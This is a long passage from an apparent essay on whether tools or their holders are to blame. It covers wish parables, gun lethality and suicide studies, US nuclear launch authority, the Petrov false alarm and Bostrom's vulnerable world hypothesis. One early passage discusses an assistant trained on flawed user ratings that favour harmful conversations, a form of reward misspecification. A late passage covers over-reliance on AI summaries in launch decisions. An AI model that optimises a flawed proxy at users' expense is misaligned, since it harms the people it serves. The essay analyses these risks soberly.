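Raghavan and Schneier also say that King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, couldn't have listed all the necessary exceptions in advance. On Schneier's blog, a reader of their essay using the name A Nonny Bunny replied that of course he could have, for example by asking for the power to turn only rocks into gold. The same reader suggested telling an AI not to do things that no reasonable person would want.

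The first suggestion, the narrower wish, would have saved Midas's daughter because it changes so little. The second would be useless with the Outcome Pump, but a language model can interpret the word "reasonable". Whether the model then acts on the instruction depends on its training.

The problem of the proxy also arises in training. Developers reward a model for outputs that score well on some measure, and the measure usually leaves something out. In Sharma and colleagues' study, user ratings favoured potentially harmful conversations. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings would be in much the same position as the designers of the recommendation system. A user might then word his request perfectly and still suffer from a careless wish that the company had made months earlier. Changing the company's measure might remove that harm, but changing the user wouldn't.

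Better understanding also has a drawback, which Wiener noticed when he compared machines to slaves. A slaveholder wants a slave who is intelligent enough to be useful and also completely obedient, and Wiener thought that nobody could fully have both. An assistant that follows what its user means must sometimes depart from what he said, so he has to trust its judgement about when to do so.

### What a parable can prove

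In 2007, the year he invented the Outcome Pump, Yudkowsky also warned against using stories as evidence. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complains that people who hear about advanced AI immediately ask whether it will be like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They don't believe the films, but they reason as if the events had happened on another planet and might happen here too.

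A novelist can't assign probabilities to several outcomes as a forecaster can. Yudkowsky imagines a hero who boards an alien spacecraft with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and a crowbar with 20 percent. Nobody would want to read that, so the novelist picks one weapon and one ending, and chooses them to make a good story. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that films rarely show humanity dying out suddenly and without warning, though this may be much more likely than a heroic victory over robots.

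The objection also applies to wishes. Jacobs decided that the paw would kill the son. If he had let the father find £200 in a drawer, nobody would have remembered the story. Raghavan and Schneier say that the same warning appears in every culture over thousands of years. This suggests that people everywhere have worried about getting what they ask for, or that they enjoy stories about it, but it isn't evidence of how often wishes go wrong. Some stories don't carry the warning at all. Aladdin gets a palace and a princess from the genie of the lamp, and neither wish backfires. He loses them for a while because a magician steals the lamp, and the genie obeys the magician just as readily.

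Yudkowsky would have broken his own rule if he had offered the pump as evidence that advanced AI will probably kill people. But a story can serve the more modest purpose of refuting a general claim. If someone claims that a perfectly obedient tool can't do harm in well-meaning hands, one coherent story in which it does is enough to refute him, as one counterexample would be in mathematics. The reader still has to check that the harm follows from the tool's obedience and not from another cause the author has slipped in. "The Monkey's Paw" fails this check because the intentions of the paw's maker contribute to the harm, and the pump passes only if the user makes it push hard enough.

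Even a sound counterexample proves only that such a harm is possible. To learn whether it could happen outside the story, we have to look for the same mechanism in the world. A factory that keeps producing bottles nobody wants is a more realistic case than a time machine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is also invented, but they state their assumptions, so anyone can change one and work out the result again. Doing this shows that leaving out one thing may do much less damage than leaving out two.

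Readers can treat a story in the same way, by changing one detail and seeing whether they still blame the same thing. Suppose the soldier had warned the father that the £200 would come from his son's death. If the father wished for it anyway, the paw would do exactly what it does in Jacobs's version, but the father's knowledge would make him a murderer and the paw his weapon. If Goethe's sorcerer had come home and been unable to stop the broom either, the boy's ignorance would matter much less, and most readers would blame the spell. And if the fish's gifts had been enchanted to make the wife want more each time, she would look more like a victim than a glutton.

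These changes show which facts to look for in a real case. With an AI agent, for instance, it matters whether the user could have foreseen the damage, whether anyone could have stopped the damage in time, and whether using the agent had changed what the user wanted. An investigator has to find out such facts, which Goethe and Jacobs could make up to suit their stories.

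## Guns and the people who fire them

"Guns don't kill people, people kill people" is probably the best-known answer to whether a tool or its holder is at fault. Americans were using versions of it to argue against gun laws by the 1910s, and the National Rifle Association (NRA) later made it one of its main slogans. Guns are a good case for the substitution test, because police files and death records show what happened when similar people had different weapons, or none.

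The slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" is literally true, since guns don't act on their own. People who use it usually mean something stronger. They may mean that the weapon makes little difference because a determined killer will always find a way, which is a claim about causes that researchers can test. Or they may mean that the killer should get all the blame, which is a moral claim that researchers can't confirm or refute with death records.

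### Whether a gun can have values

The slogan rests on the neutrality thesis, which the philosopher Joseph Pitt defended at length in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). According to Heyndels, explicit defences of the thesis are hard to find, and Pitt's is a clear exception.

Pitt takes a value to be a preference for some state of affairs that motivates a person to act. If an object contained a value, he argues, we should be able to find it there. But a blueprint of a bridge shows only heights, depths and materials, and the finished bridge is only stone and pavement. People also see different things in the same object. A university president may see a football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player sees it as a step towards a professional career.

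Pitt grants that engineers weigh money against safety when they choose how to build a ceiling. But he thinks this shows only the trivial point that human decisions involve values. He also worries that people who blame machines are making excuses for themselves.

He chose a bridge because of a famous argument by the political theorist Langdon Winner, who claimed in 1980 that some artifacts favour particular arrangements of power. In his example, the planner Robert Moses built the overpasses above Long Island's parkways too low for buses so that Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport couldn't reach the beaches. Winner also thought that some technologies practically require a certain kind of authority, as the atom bomb requires a strict chain of command.

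The French sociologist Bruno Latour discussed the NRA's slogan in *Pandora's Hope* (1999). He thought that a man holding a gun is a different actor from the same man unarmed, and that the gun is different too once someone is holding it. A man who wanted only to hurt his enemy may want to kill him once he has a gun. Latour concluded that responsibility for the act belongs to the combination of man and gun.

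Latour's claim about goals is partly causal, and it may hold for some people but not others. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Boaz Miller (2021) raises this difficulty for a similar argument by the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of non-combat military service, and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with the memoir of Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx. The gun made Canada feel like a superhero, and he was sure he would eventually fire it if he kept carrying it.

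Miller rejects neutrality for a different reason. He proposes that an object embodies a value if it has physical features that a value-laden function requires and that nothing else could reasonably justify. City benches with high bars between the seats are one example, because the bars stop homeless people from sleeping there. Miller adds that such values outlast the people who built them in. Moses's overpasses are still the same height, although laws and attitudes on race have changed a great deal since his time.

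Miller's principle depends largely on whether a feature has another justification. Miller acknowledges that historians dispute the story about Moses, but assumes it is true for the sake of argument. If Moses had built the bridges low simply because that was cheaper, they would still have kept the same families from the beach, but the principle would give no reason to call the bridges racist. The principle also has little application to an ordinary handgun, since the features that let a robber kill a shopkeeper would also let the shopkeeper defend himself. It applies much better to a pistol designed to get past metal detectors.

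Even if Pitt is right that guns have no values, it doesn't follow that governments should leave them alone. A cliff has no values either, but a council may still put up a fence if people keep falling off. Guns could likewise increase the number of deaths without having values.

A gun's effect on deaths doesn't imply that the person who fired it is less guilty. Several people can be fully to blame for the same killing, so a dealer who knowingly sells a pistol to a murderer doesn't reduce the murderer's guilt. Pitt is right that people shouldn't use machines as an excuse, but Miller points out that arms manufacturers can also use the claim that technology is neutral as an excuse.

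### The same shooting with a smaller gun

To test whether the weapon matters, researchers would ideally give different guns to people with the same intentions. Braga and Cook came as close to this as police records allow in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury* (2018). They followed the legal scholar Franklin Zimring, who had compared fatal and nonfatal shootings in 1972 and found that victims were more likely to die if the gun had a larger calibre, roughly the width of the bullet.

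Braga and Cook took nearly all the criminal gun homicides in Boston from 2010 to 2014 and a random sample of the people who survived being shot. They knew the calibre in 367 cases:

| Calibre | Died | Survived | Odds of death compared with small calibre, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (such as .22) | 23 | 38 | 1 |
| Medium (such as 9 mm) | 100 | 113 | 2.25 |
| Large (such as .45) | 60 | 33 | 4.54 |

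The odds of death are the number who died divided by the number who survived. Half the people in the table died, but only because the sample includes fewer than a third of Boston's survivors. Across the United States, about one in six victims of criminal shootings dies. The adjustment accounts for the victim's age, sex, race and criminal record, and for where the shooting happened. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 1.37 to 3.70 for medium calibres and 2.37 to 8.70 for large ones.

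Braga and Cook estimated that if every shooter had used a small-calibre gun and hit the same people in the same places, Boston would have had 39.5 percent fewer gun homicides. That estimate may be too high. The counts in the table give unadjusted odds ratios of only about 1.5 and 3.0, and adjustment shouldn't change them so much if, as Braga and Cook argue, calibre is unrelated to the other characteristics of the shootings. The reduction is about a third if we count each survivor in the sample about three times, to match the real number of survivors, and then apply the small-calibre death rate to everyone.

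A reduction of a third would still be very large, provided that the people with bigger guns weren't simply more determined to kill. Braga and Cook couldn't measure intention directly, so they checked the number of shots, the number and location of wounds, and the circumstances of the attack. They found no significant relation between any of these and calibre. A man who wanted his victim dead would presumably fire more often or aim at the head. There is no sign that shooters with larger guns were more determined, though they may have been in some way the files didn't record.

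The holder's aim matters too, and so does luck. Among people hit only once, 84 of the 134 survivors had wounds in the arms, shoulders or legs, compared with 1 of the 64 who died. Some shooters presumably aimed better or were more determined to kill, but victims who died would often have survived if the bullet had taken a slightly different path. Courts punish murder much more severely than a shooting that the victim survives, as if the outcome showed what the shooter intended, so two people with the same gun and the same intention can receive very different sentences because one victim happened to move.

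### Handguns and suicide

Many people who attempt suicide are in a short crisis, and most who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. For someone in such a crisis, having a gun in the house may matter a great deal. The slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" leaves this out because it suggests someone whose mind is made up.

*Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* (Studdert et al., 2020) followed 26.3 million adults for up to twelve years. None had a recorded handgun purchase at the start, and 676,425 acquired a handgun during the study. The table gives hazard ratios, which compare owners' death rate with that of non-owners, adjusted for age, race, neighbourhood and ownership of rifles or shotguns.

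| Cause of death | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide by any method | 3.34 | 7.16 |
| Suicide by firearm | 7.82 | 35.15 |
| Suicide by other methods | 0.64 | 1.01 |

The owners didn't die by other suicide methods more often than non-owners, as they should have if they had been more suicidal to begin with. Their overall suicide rate was higher, which it shouldn't have been if guns had only replaced other methods. Some replacement probably occurred among men. Before adjustment, male owners had about 3 fewer suicides by other methods per 100,000 people each year than male non-owners, but 38 more by firearm.

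The main objection is that some people buy a gun because they already intend to die, and this almost certainly explains part of the result. From the day buyers could collect the gun until a month after the purchase, their rate of suicide by firearm was about a hundred times that of non-owners. But 52 percent of the owners' firearm suicides happened more than a year after the purchase, when an intention to die at the time of buying is a less likely explanation.

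Studdert and colleagues had no records of their subjects' mental health. They calculated that a hidden difference between owners and non-owners could explain the whole result only if it raised the risk of suicide about sixfold and was six times as common among owners. National surveys have found similar rates of depression and suicidal thoughts among people with and without guns, which makes such a difference unlikely. Among women who didn't own a gun, the suicide rate was also 43 percent higher for those who had come to live with a handgun owner. These women hadn't bought the gun, so their own plans for suicide can't easily explain the higher rate.

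The risk to any one owner is still small, as fewer than one in 500 of the new owners died by firearm suicide during the study. The gun is dangerous mainly in combination with a crisis, so the danger comes from the two together, like the harm from the strong tool and the ill-meaning holder in the invented table.

### Whether the sight of a gun makes people aggressive

In the cases discussed so far, the gun has only made it easier for people to do what they wanted at the time, which fits amplification. Latour goes further, claiming that a gun can give its holder a new goal. Santa Clara University's *Time to re-think a bad slogan* similarly argues that having a gun can gradually get people used to killing. Psychologists have mostly tested whether seeing a weapon changes people immediately.

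The research began with Berkowitz and LePage's *Weapons as Aggression-Eliciting Stimuli* (1967). They gave 100 male students either one or seven electric shocks, supposedly from another student, and then let them shock him in return. Some had a rifle and a revolver beside the shock key, while others had badminton racquets or nothing. The students who had received seven shocks gave the most in return when the guns were there. But the blog post *The weapons priming effect* (2016) points out that each group had only about 14 students, so a few unusually angry ones could have made a large difference.

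Other psychologists had trouble repeating the result. *The weapons priming effect, pt. 2* (2016) describes a meta-analysis from 1990 in which the typical group was even smaller, with about 11 people. When weapons were the only cue to aggression, the average effect was close to zero.

Supporters thought that weapons work by bringing aggressive thoughts to mind. *Does the gun pull the trigger* (Anderson, Benjamin and Bartholow, 1998) tested this by showing people a weapon or something harmless, then timing how quickly they read a word aloud. People read aggressive words faster after seeing a weapon. This is some evidence that weapons prompt aggressive thoughts, but it doesn't show that they make people want to hurt anyone.

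A larger meta-analysis, *Effects of Weapons on Aggressive Thoughts, Angry Feelings, Hostile Appraisals* (2018), by Arlin Benjamin, Brad Bushman and a colleague, combined 78 studies with 7,668 participants. Retraction Watch's *Prominent video game-violence researcher loses another paper to retraction* (2018) reports that an outside researcher, Joseph Hilgard, discovered that Benjamin had miscoded some of the data in the original version. After the correction, Benjamin said that weapons still appeared to affect people's thoughts and how hostile they judged others to be, but that the evidence on aggressive behaviour was no longer conclusive. Pictures of guns also had a larger average effect than real guns, which he couldn't easily explain.

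Even the finding about thoughts is less secure than one might assume from the number of studies. *Postscript to the Preceding* (2024), written by a member of the group behind this research, acknowledges that almost all the experiments on weapons and aggressive thoughts come from a very small circle of colleagues and students who used much the same methods. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) criticizes such research more generally because failed experiments often go unpublished, as with the list of power-posing studies. Combining the published results can't make up for the missing ones.

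Holding a gun may affect perception rather than desire. Earlier experiments suggested that people holding a gun are biased towards seeing guns in other people's hands. *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns* reports a randomised trial that failed to reproduce this on the original measure of bias, though the claim in its title is based on other measures. If the effect is real, a frightened man with a gun could shoot someone holding a phone, even though the gun hadn't made him any more eager to kill.

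People who spend a lot of time around guns may react to them differently from students in a laboratory. Ridge, Hawk and McCombs (2022), in *Exposure to Firearms May Not Elicit Aggressive Reactions*, surveyed visitors to gun shows and found that those with permits to carry a concealed weapon scored lower on aggressive thoughts. Ridge and colleagues suggest that long exposure weakens the effect, but calmer people might also be more likely to get a permit.

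None of these experiments tests what happened to Canada, who carried a gun for protection in a neighbourhood where he expected to need it. His account is good evidence that a gun can change how someone feels, but one memoir can't show how often this leads to a shooting. For many people it doesn't, as Miller's broomstick example illustrates.

### The same guns in different hands

The strongest case for blaming the holder comes from who gets shot and why. In Braga and Cook's sample, 92 percent of the victims were male, and their average age was about 27. They had faced criminal charges in court an average of twelve times. Where the police knew the motive, about two thirds of the shootings involved gangs, and roughly another sixth involved drugs. Three police districts, Roxbury, Mattapan and Dorchester, accounted for 73 percent of the victims.

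These figures describe victims, and the files contain less about shooters, many of whom the police never identify. But members of feuding gangs mostly shoot one another, so the shooters were probably similar young men. Many other people in and around Boston own guns and never shoot anybody. If a retired teacher had the 9 mm pistol instead of the young man, nearly all the danger to others would be gone. Giving the young man a smaller gun would remove only some of it.

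Places with about the same number of guns can also differ greatly in violence. The Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, estimated that civilians in both Canada and Uruguay owned about 35 guns per 100 residents in 2017. Uruguay's homicide rate the following year was roughly six times Canada's. The mix of guns probably differs between the two countries, because Canada restricts handguns more tightly than hunting rifles, but the comparison still shows that the number of guns doesn't determine the number of killings.

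Violence can also fall while people keep buying guns. Spitzer, Pear and colleagues (2020), in *Incidence, Distribution, and Lethality of Firearm Injuries in California*, found that nonfatal gun injuries from assaults fell by 46 percent between 2005 and 2015. Over roughly the same years, hundreds of thousands of Californians in Studdert and colleagues' study bought their first handgun. Something must have changed in how people used their guns, or in who had them. But the share of all gunshot injuries that were fatal rose by about a fifth.

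If the danger lies mainly in people, those who can't get guns may use other weapons instead. RAND, an American research organisation, asked gun policy experts what share of the gun homicides prevented by a policy would happen anyway by other means. Braga and Cook report that the median answer was 90 percent among experts who favoured permissive laws and 20 percent among those who favoured restrictive ones. So if a law prevented 100 gun homicides, the first group would expect it to save 10 lives and the second group 80.

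The Boston results count against the higher figure. Shooters with small-calibre guns didn't compensate by firing more shots or aiming better. If they had been determined to kill with whatever they had, they should have done so, and their victims should have died about as often. Switching from a gun to a knife is a bigger change than switching from a .45 to a .22, because an attacker has to get close to stab a rival. Some would do it anyway. A man who kills his wife at home may not need a gun, but someone who fires at a rival from a passing car could hardly use a knife instead.

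### Restricting weapons and screening buyers

People who think the weapon matters most will want to restrict the deadliest kinds. American legislators have concentrated on assault weapons, mostly semi-automatic rifles with military features, because of their use in mass shootings. Barnard, Wright-Kelly and colleagues (2025) note in *Firearm Type and Number of People Killed* that mass shootings account for less than 1 percent of American gun deaths. In Boston, only one of the 183 homicides in which the calibre was known involved a rifle cartridge. Bans on assault weapons therefore leave out nearly all the guns that account for the difference Braga and Cook found.

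The evidence on assault-weapon bans is mixed. Barnard and colleagues cite one study that linked the 1994 federal ban with fewer mass shootings, and another in which violence with assault weapons fell after an age restriction on buyers. They also cite research in which mass shootings with handguns were deadlier than those with rifles, though that research was limited in its coverage and methods. In its 2023 review of research on American gun laws, RAND judged the evidence on whether assault-weapon bans reduce homicide inconclusive.

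A restriction on larger-calibre pistols would apply to many more killings. But Braga and Cook's estimate is for the immediate replacement of every such gun. Americans already own hundreds of millions of firearms, so a ban on new sales would take decades to have its full effect, and a gang member could keep using an old 9 mm until then. Braga and Cook say their result doesn't show that any particular law would be worthwhile.

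Screening buyers is meant to control who gets a gun without changing the gun itself. The 2023 RAND review found moderate evidence that background checks by gun dealers reduce gun homicides, which is stronger evidence than it found for banning assault weapons. But screening doesn't stop people who get guns without going through a dealer. If the shooters in Boston had records like those of their victims, many of them probably couldn't have passed a check and so got their guns some other way. Dealer checks can affect those shooters only by making guns scarcer or more expensive on the street.

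There is less evidence about broader powers to refuse a buyer. *How local prevention efforts and state regulations intersect to reduce fatal shootings* compared American cities by modelling eleven factors, including a state's authority to deny purchases for public safety. The final model picked out 28 cities by their combinations of factors, and 25 of them were in the third with the lowest rates of fatal shootings. The fit is good, but with so many factors and so few cities, the study can't show how much any one policy contributed.

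Screening is weaker against suicide, because many people who later die were not in crisis when they bought the gun. California checks almost all legal buyers, including those who buy from private sellers, and makes them wait ten days. The new owners Studdert and colleagues followed had a high suicide rate despite both rules. One died by firearm suicide during the waiting period, and 172 did so in the twenty days after it. The wait may have saved others, who don't appear in these figures, but it wasn't long enough for everyone.

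Extreme risk protection orders are meant for people who become dangerous after they own a gun. A court can order a person's guns temporarily removed if it finds that he is likely to hurt himself or someone else. *Updated Estimate of the Number of Extreme Risk Protection Orders Needed* uses the Californian data to estimate how many orders it takes to prevent one suicide. Any such estimate depends on how many people under these orders would have died if they had kept their guns, which nobody can observe. The orders work only if a relative or a police officer notices the danger and asks a court to act in time.

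## Nuclear weapons in few hands and in many

A government that wants gun owners to be safer has to screen millions of people. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and in the United States one person can order their use, so whether millions of people live could depend on that person's character.

### How a launch order passes

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the US president's "sole authority", the power to order a nuclear launch even if every adviser in the room objects. The Congressional Research Service adds that if he decides to launch, the military leaders who advised him must pass on the order and carry it out.

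Suppose satellites detect the heat of missiles leaving Russia. Officers check the signal against other information and call more and more senior people until they reach the US president. Experts estimate that he would have less than ten minutes to decide what to do. A military aide follows him everywhere with a briefcase, the "football", which holds a list of prepared strikes. The president chooses one and reads out a code from a plastic card, which only proves who he is. A command centre at the Pentagon could then turn his order into a coded message of about 150 characters within a minute. Missiles in silos could leave two minutes after their crews receive the message, and missiles on submarines after about fifteen, and nobody can call them back once they are launched.

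Five crews of two officers control each squadron of fifty silo missiles, and the missiles launch if any two crews turn their keys. One rogue crew therefore can't start a war, but the launch would still go ahead if six of the ten officers refused. The designers wanted the president to need the consent of very few people, because they thought an enemy would attack if it doubted that he could retaliate.

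The president could also contact the military himself and ask for a strike when nobody is attacking. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers would ask what was going on, and that they must refuse an unlawful order. They would have time to ask, since no missiles would be on the way. But this protection depends on a few senior officers, because the crews underground see only the coded message and cannot judge whether the order is lawful.

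The protection is also weaker in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon planner, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians could be legal if it would save 170 million Americans. He wasn't very worried about a president who goes mad on an ordinary day, but he saw little protection against one who is erratic during a war.

### What Schlesinger may have told the generals

According to the usual story, in the summer of 1974, when Richard Nixon was about to resign over the Watergate scandal, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told officers to check with him or Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order from Nixon. This is the best-known attempt to restrain a president. It may never have happened, though Knight-Boyle tells it as fact.

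TIME traces how the story arose. Nixon had reportedly alarmed people by saying he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead 25 minutes later. That spring Joseph Laitin, a former White House press official, asked Schlesinger whether a president could order a nuclear strike without his defense secretary knowing. About two weeks after Nixon's resignation, the New York Times reported that Schlesinger had kept unusually close control over the chain of command. Its source, a senior Pentagon official, said Schlesinger had worried that Nixon or an aide might call on military units to block the constitutional process. This sounds more like a fear of troops in Washington than of a nuclear strike, and the official called the concern hypothetical.

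History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that the whole account comes from Schlesinger, and that no documents or other officials support it. The messages that did go out were bland. The day before Nixon resigned, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked commanders to be more vigilant, and the next day Schlesinger promised them that the department would be loyal to Gerald Ford. Thomas Moorer, a former chairman, later called Schlesinger's message "ridiculous" because no officer could act outside the chain of command.

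Some journalists reply that Schlesinger would have been foolish to put such instructions in writing. The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History* says he spoke only "elliptically" to the chairman. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, credits him with ensuring that Nixon gave the military no improper orders, but it may rely on the same account. The lack of documents proves little, but it is harder to explain why none of the officers who supposedly received the instructions ever confirmed them.

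Even if the story is true, it describes a poor safeguard. Knight-Boyle points out that the officers would have had no duty to obey Schlesinger instead of the president. The same was true in early 2021, when General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him if Donald Trump ordered a launch. A defense secretary who can quietly block a president's orders also holds power over the weapons, and another secretary might use that power for worse reasons.

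### The false alarm of 1983

A wise and decent holder can still start a nuclear war if he receives false information. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that received signals from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer wrongly reported that the United States had launched a missile, and within minutes it reported four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations with Washington were very bad.

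Petrov's job was to tell his superiors what the satellites had detected, and he had no power to launch missiles himself. He told them it was a false alarm, though he said in later interviews that he had thought it was about as likely to be real as false. He reasoned that the Americans would start a war with hundreds of missiles rather than five, and he knew the satellite system was new and had flaws. Ground radar showed nothing, although real missiles wouldn't have come within its range yet. No missiles arrived, and investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had registered on the satellites' sensors as rocket exhaust.

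The false alarm came entirely from the warning system. Soviet engineers later added a check against a satellite in a different orbit, which would probably have prevented it. Petrov's contribution was to report a false alarm to his superiors. He thought his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to follow orders, might have reported an attack.

We can't conclude that a report from another officer in Petrov's place would have led to war. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that one source of warning could not have led to a launch, because the leadership also needed confirmation from radar and intelligence. The mission had an interest in saying so, but a leader who heard about five missiles might well have waited.

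Some invented numbers show why he was right to be doubtful. If the system gives one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, there will be a hundred false alarms for every real attack, so an officer who hears the siren should assume a fault. But if a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 20 a year, there will be only two false alarms for every real attack, and the same siren will be much harder to dismiss. In January 2018, an emergency worker in Hawaii pressed the wrong button and warned the whole state of an incoming missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a text message correcting the mistake. The military had detected nothing, and the alert passed without disaster, but Knight-Boyle asks how people would have interpreted it during a conflict with a nuclear power.

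False alarms are dangerous mainly because a leader may feel he has to act before he can be sure an attack is real. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the US Air Force wanted missiles it could launch within minutes, and built the Minuteman with this in mind. The Minuteman sits in a silo whose location the enemy knows, so a president who waits for certainty could lose his missiles. Ronald Reagan complained that he would have six minutes to decide what to do about a blip on a radar scope. Submarines are much harder to find, so a president who relied on them could wait to see whether any warheads exploded and still retaliate. Removing the silo missiles would therefore make false alarms less dangerous even if presidents' judgment did not improve.

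### Whether the bomb needs a single commander

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Langdon Winner argued that the atom bomb requires a strict chain of command because it is too destructive to control any other way. This claim is harder to dismiss than his story about the low bridges. Moses could have built his bridges higher, but no redesign would let a country run its nuclear weapons by a vote of the soldiers who guard them. If Winner is right, the bomb shapes how power is organized around it no matter who holds it, which contradicts the neutrality thesis.

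American history supports him only in part. Harry Truman played little part in the written order to bomb Hiroshima, which General Leslie Groves drafted and the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved. Truman took control of the weapons in August 1945, and in 1948 the National Security Council made the president's authority official policy. But communications were slow, so in the 1950s Dwight Eisenhower allowed certain commanders to use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they couldn't reach him in time. For about a decade, standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if China was not involved.

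McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy in 1961 that a subordinate commander who couldn't reach him could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Lyndon Johnson cut back commanders' advance permissions to use nuclear weapons in 1968, and the last one seems to have ended in 1992. So the United States kept nuclear weapons for decades under a looser command than Winner thought possible, although the risks eventually persuaded presidents to tighten it, as he would have expected.

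Nuclear weapons may require a strict chain of command, but it doesn't need one person at the top. A rule that two officials must agree would be just as strict. Americans chose to give one person the final say. Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that logic gave no reason for the president to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and added, "History had given him this power."

### Launch decisions in 2026

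The American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons has outlasted the Cold War threat that shaped it. PolicyRisk, an unsigned online reference, lists no role for Congress in a launch decision under 2026 law. It notes that New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that past reforms aimed to stop rogue commanders and accidents, while reformers now want to prevent an unwise first strike by the president.

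Requiring a second official to agree to a first strike would be one way to limit a president's power to use nuclear weapons. It needn't slow down retaliation, because the rule would apply only when nobody had attacked. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* notes that the launch procedures emphasise speed because planners feared a sudden Soviet attack, a reason that doesn't apply when a president wants to strike first. However, the rule could make America's promises to defend its allies less believable, since some of them include a threat to use nuclear weapons first.

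Governments have also begun to say how much of the decision to use nuclear weapons they would leave to AI. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to the president's decision. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision, and Congress put a similar policy into its defence act for 2025.

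These promises address Wiener's fear of a machine that decides for itself when to launch, but they do less about a machine that people rely on to know what is happening. Petrov was a human in the loop, but he was useful because he knew how the satellites could go wrong. A president with six minutes to decide and an AI's summary of the radar data would still have control, but he might have no reason of his own to doubt the summary. On the other hand, a system that compared more kinds of data might have identified the sunlight as a false signal in 1983 and raised no alarm.

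### If anyone could make a bomb

Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had taken only some glass, a metal object and a battery, a case he calls "easy nukes". A government might ban physics research or confiscate glass, but physicists abroad would make the same discovery, and pieces of glass would remain everywhere. Sooner or later people would destroy cities out of hatred, to extort money, or just to see what would happen.

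Bostrom uses the example to explain a more general hypothesis, that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of at least half in the world economy lasting more than ten years. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

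The danger in easy nukes comes from the number of holders, and a short formula shows how. Suppose each of n holders has a probability p of using the weapon in a given year, and their decisions are independent. The chance that a particular holder doesn't use it is 1 − p, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one does is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

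Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used a model with two parameters, one for how deadly a civilisation's biotechnology is and one for its psychology and society. He estimated that human civilisation's median survival time is decades to centuries. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) supplies some possible numbers of holders for a plague that could end civilisation. If making one took only advanced knowledge of genetics, perhaps 180,000 people could do it, but if it cost a billion dollars, 2,755 people and families could afford it. With p at one in a million, the formula gives these results:

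| Holders | Chance of use in a year | Time until the odds of use are even |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (states with nuclear weapons) | 0.0009% | 77,000 years |
| 2,755 (billionaires) | 0.28% | 250 years |
| 180,000 (people with advanced genetic skills) | 16% | just under 4 years |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 8 months |

The first row isn't a forecast of nuclear war. One in a million might be the share of people who would blow up a city for no ordinary reason, but states can have ordinary reasons to strike first, such as fear that the enemy is about to. Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had carried a chance of war between one in three and one in two. We also can't infer from the number of states how many people could launch. During the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters had all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

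The formula also assumes that holders decide independently, which they often wouldn't. Bostrom expects that one attack would put the idea in everyone's mind, so more people would copy it. A spreading ideology or a war could also affect many holders at once. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody is tempted, and in the tenth year each holder has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using the weapon. The average is still one in a million a year, but with a million holders the chance of at least one attack in a year falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent. However, there would be about ten attacks in the tenth year. This clustering lowers the risk to civilisation if one attack is enough to end it, but raises the risk if it takes ten.

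The holders don't have to be malicious either. Bostrom points out that when many people can each take a step alone, such as publishing the design of a weapon, somebody will probably take it even if nearly everyone thinks it unwise. A scientist might publish because she believes openness will help others build defences.

With nine holders, it makes sense to worry about each one's character. Bostrom thinks it could help a great deal if even a few powerful states became more peaceful, and that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. With a million holders, replacing any one of them does almost nothing. Even halving the number who would use the weapon might not help much. Suppose it takes between one and ten thousand such people to devastate civilisation, and the threshold is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of that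 range. Halving their number then prevents disaster only if the threshold lies between the new number and the old one, and the chance of that is about 7.5 percent. By similar reasoning, Bostrom estimates that halving the number would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 percent.

### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave a similar warning in his 2000 Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He observed that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, whereas genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might let small groups do enormous damage with little more than knowledge. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research. Bostrom considers this hopeless for technology in general, but he would discourage particular research, such as work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers.

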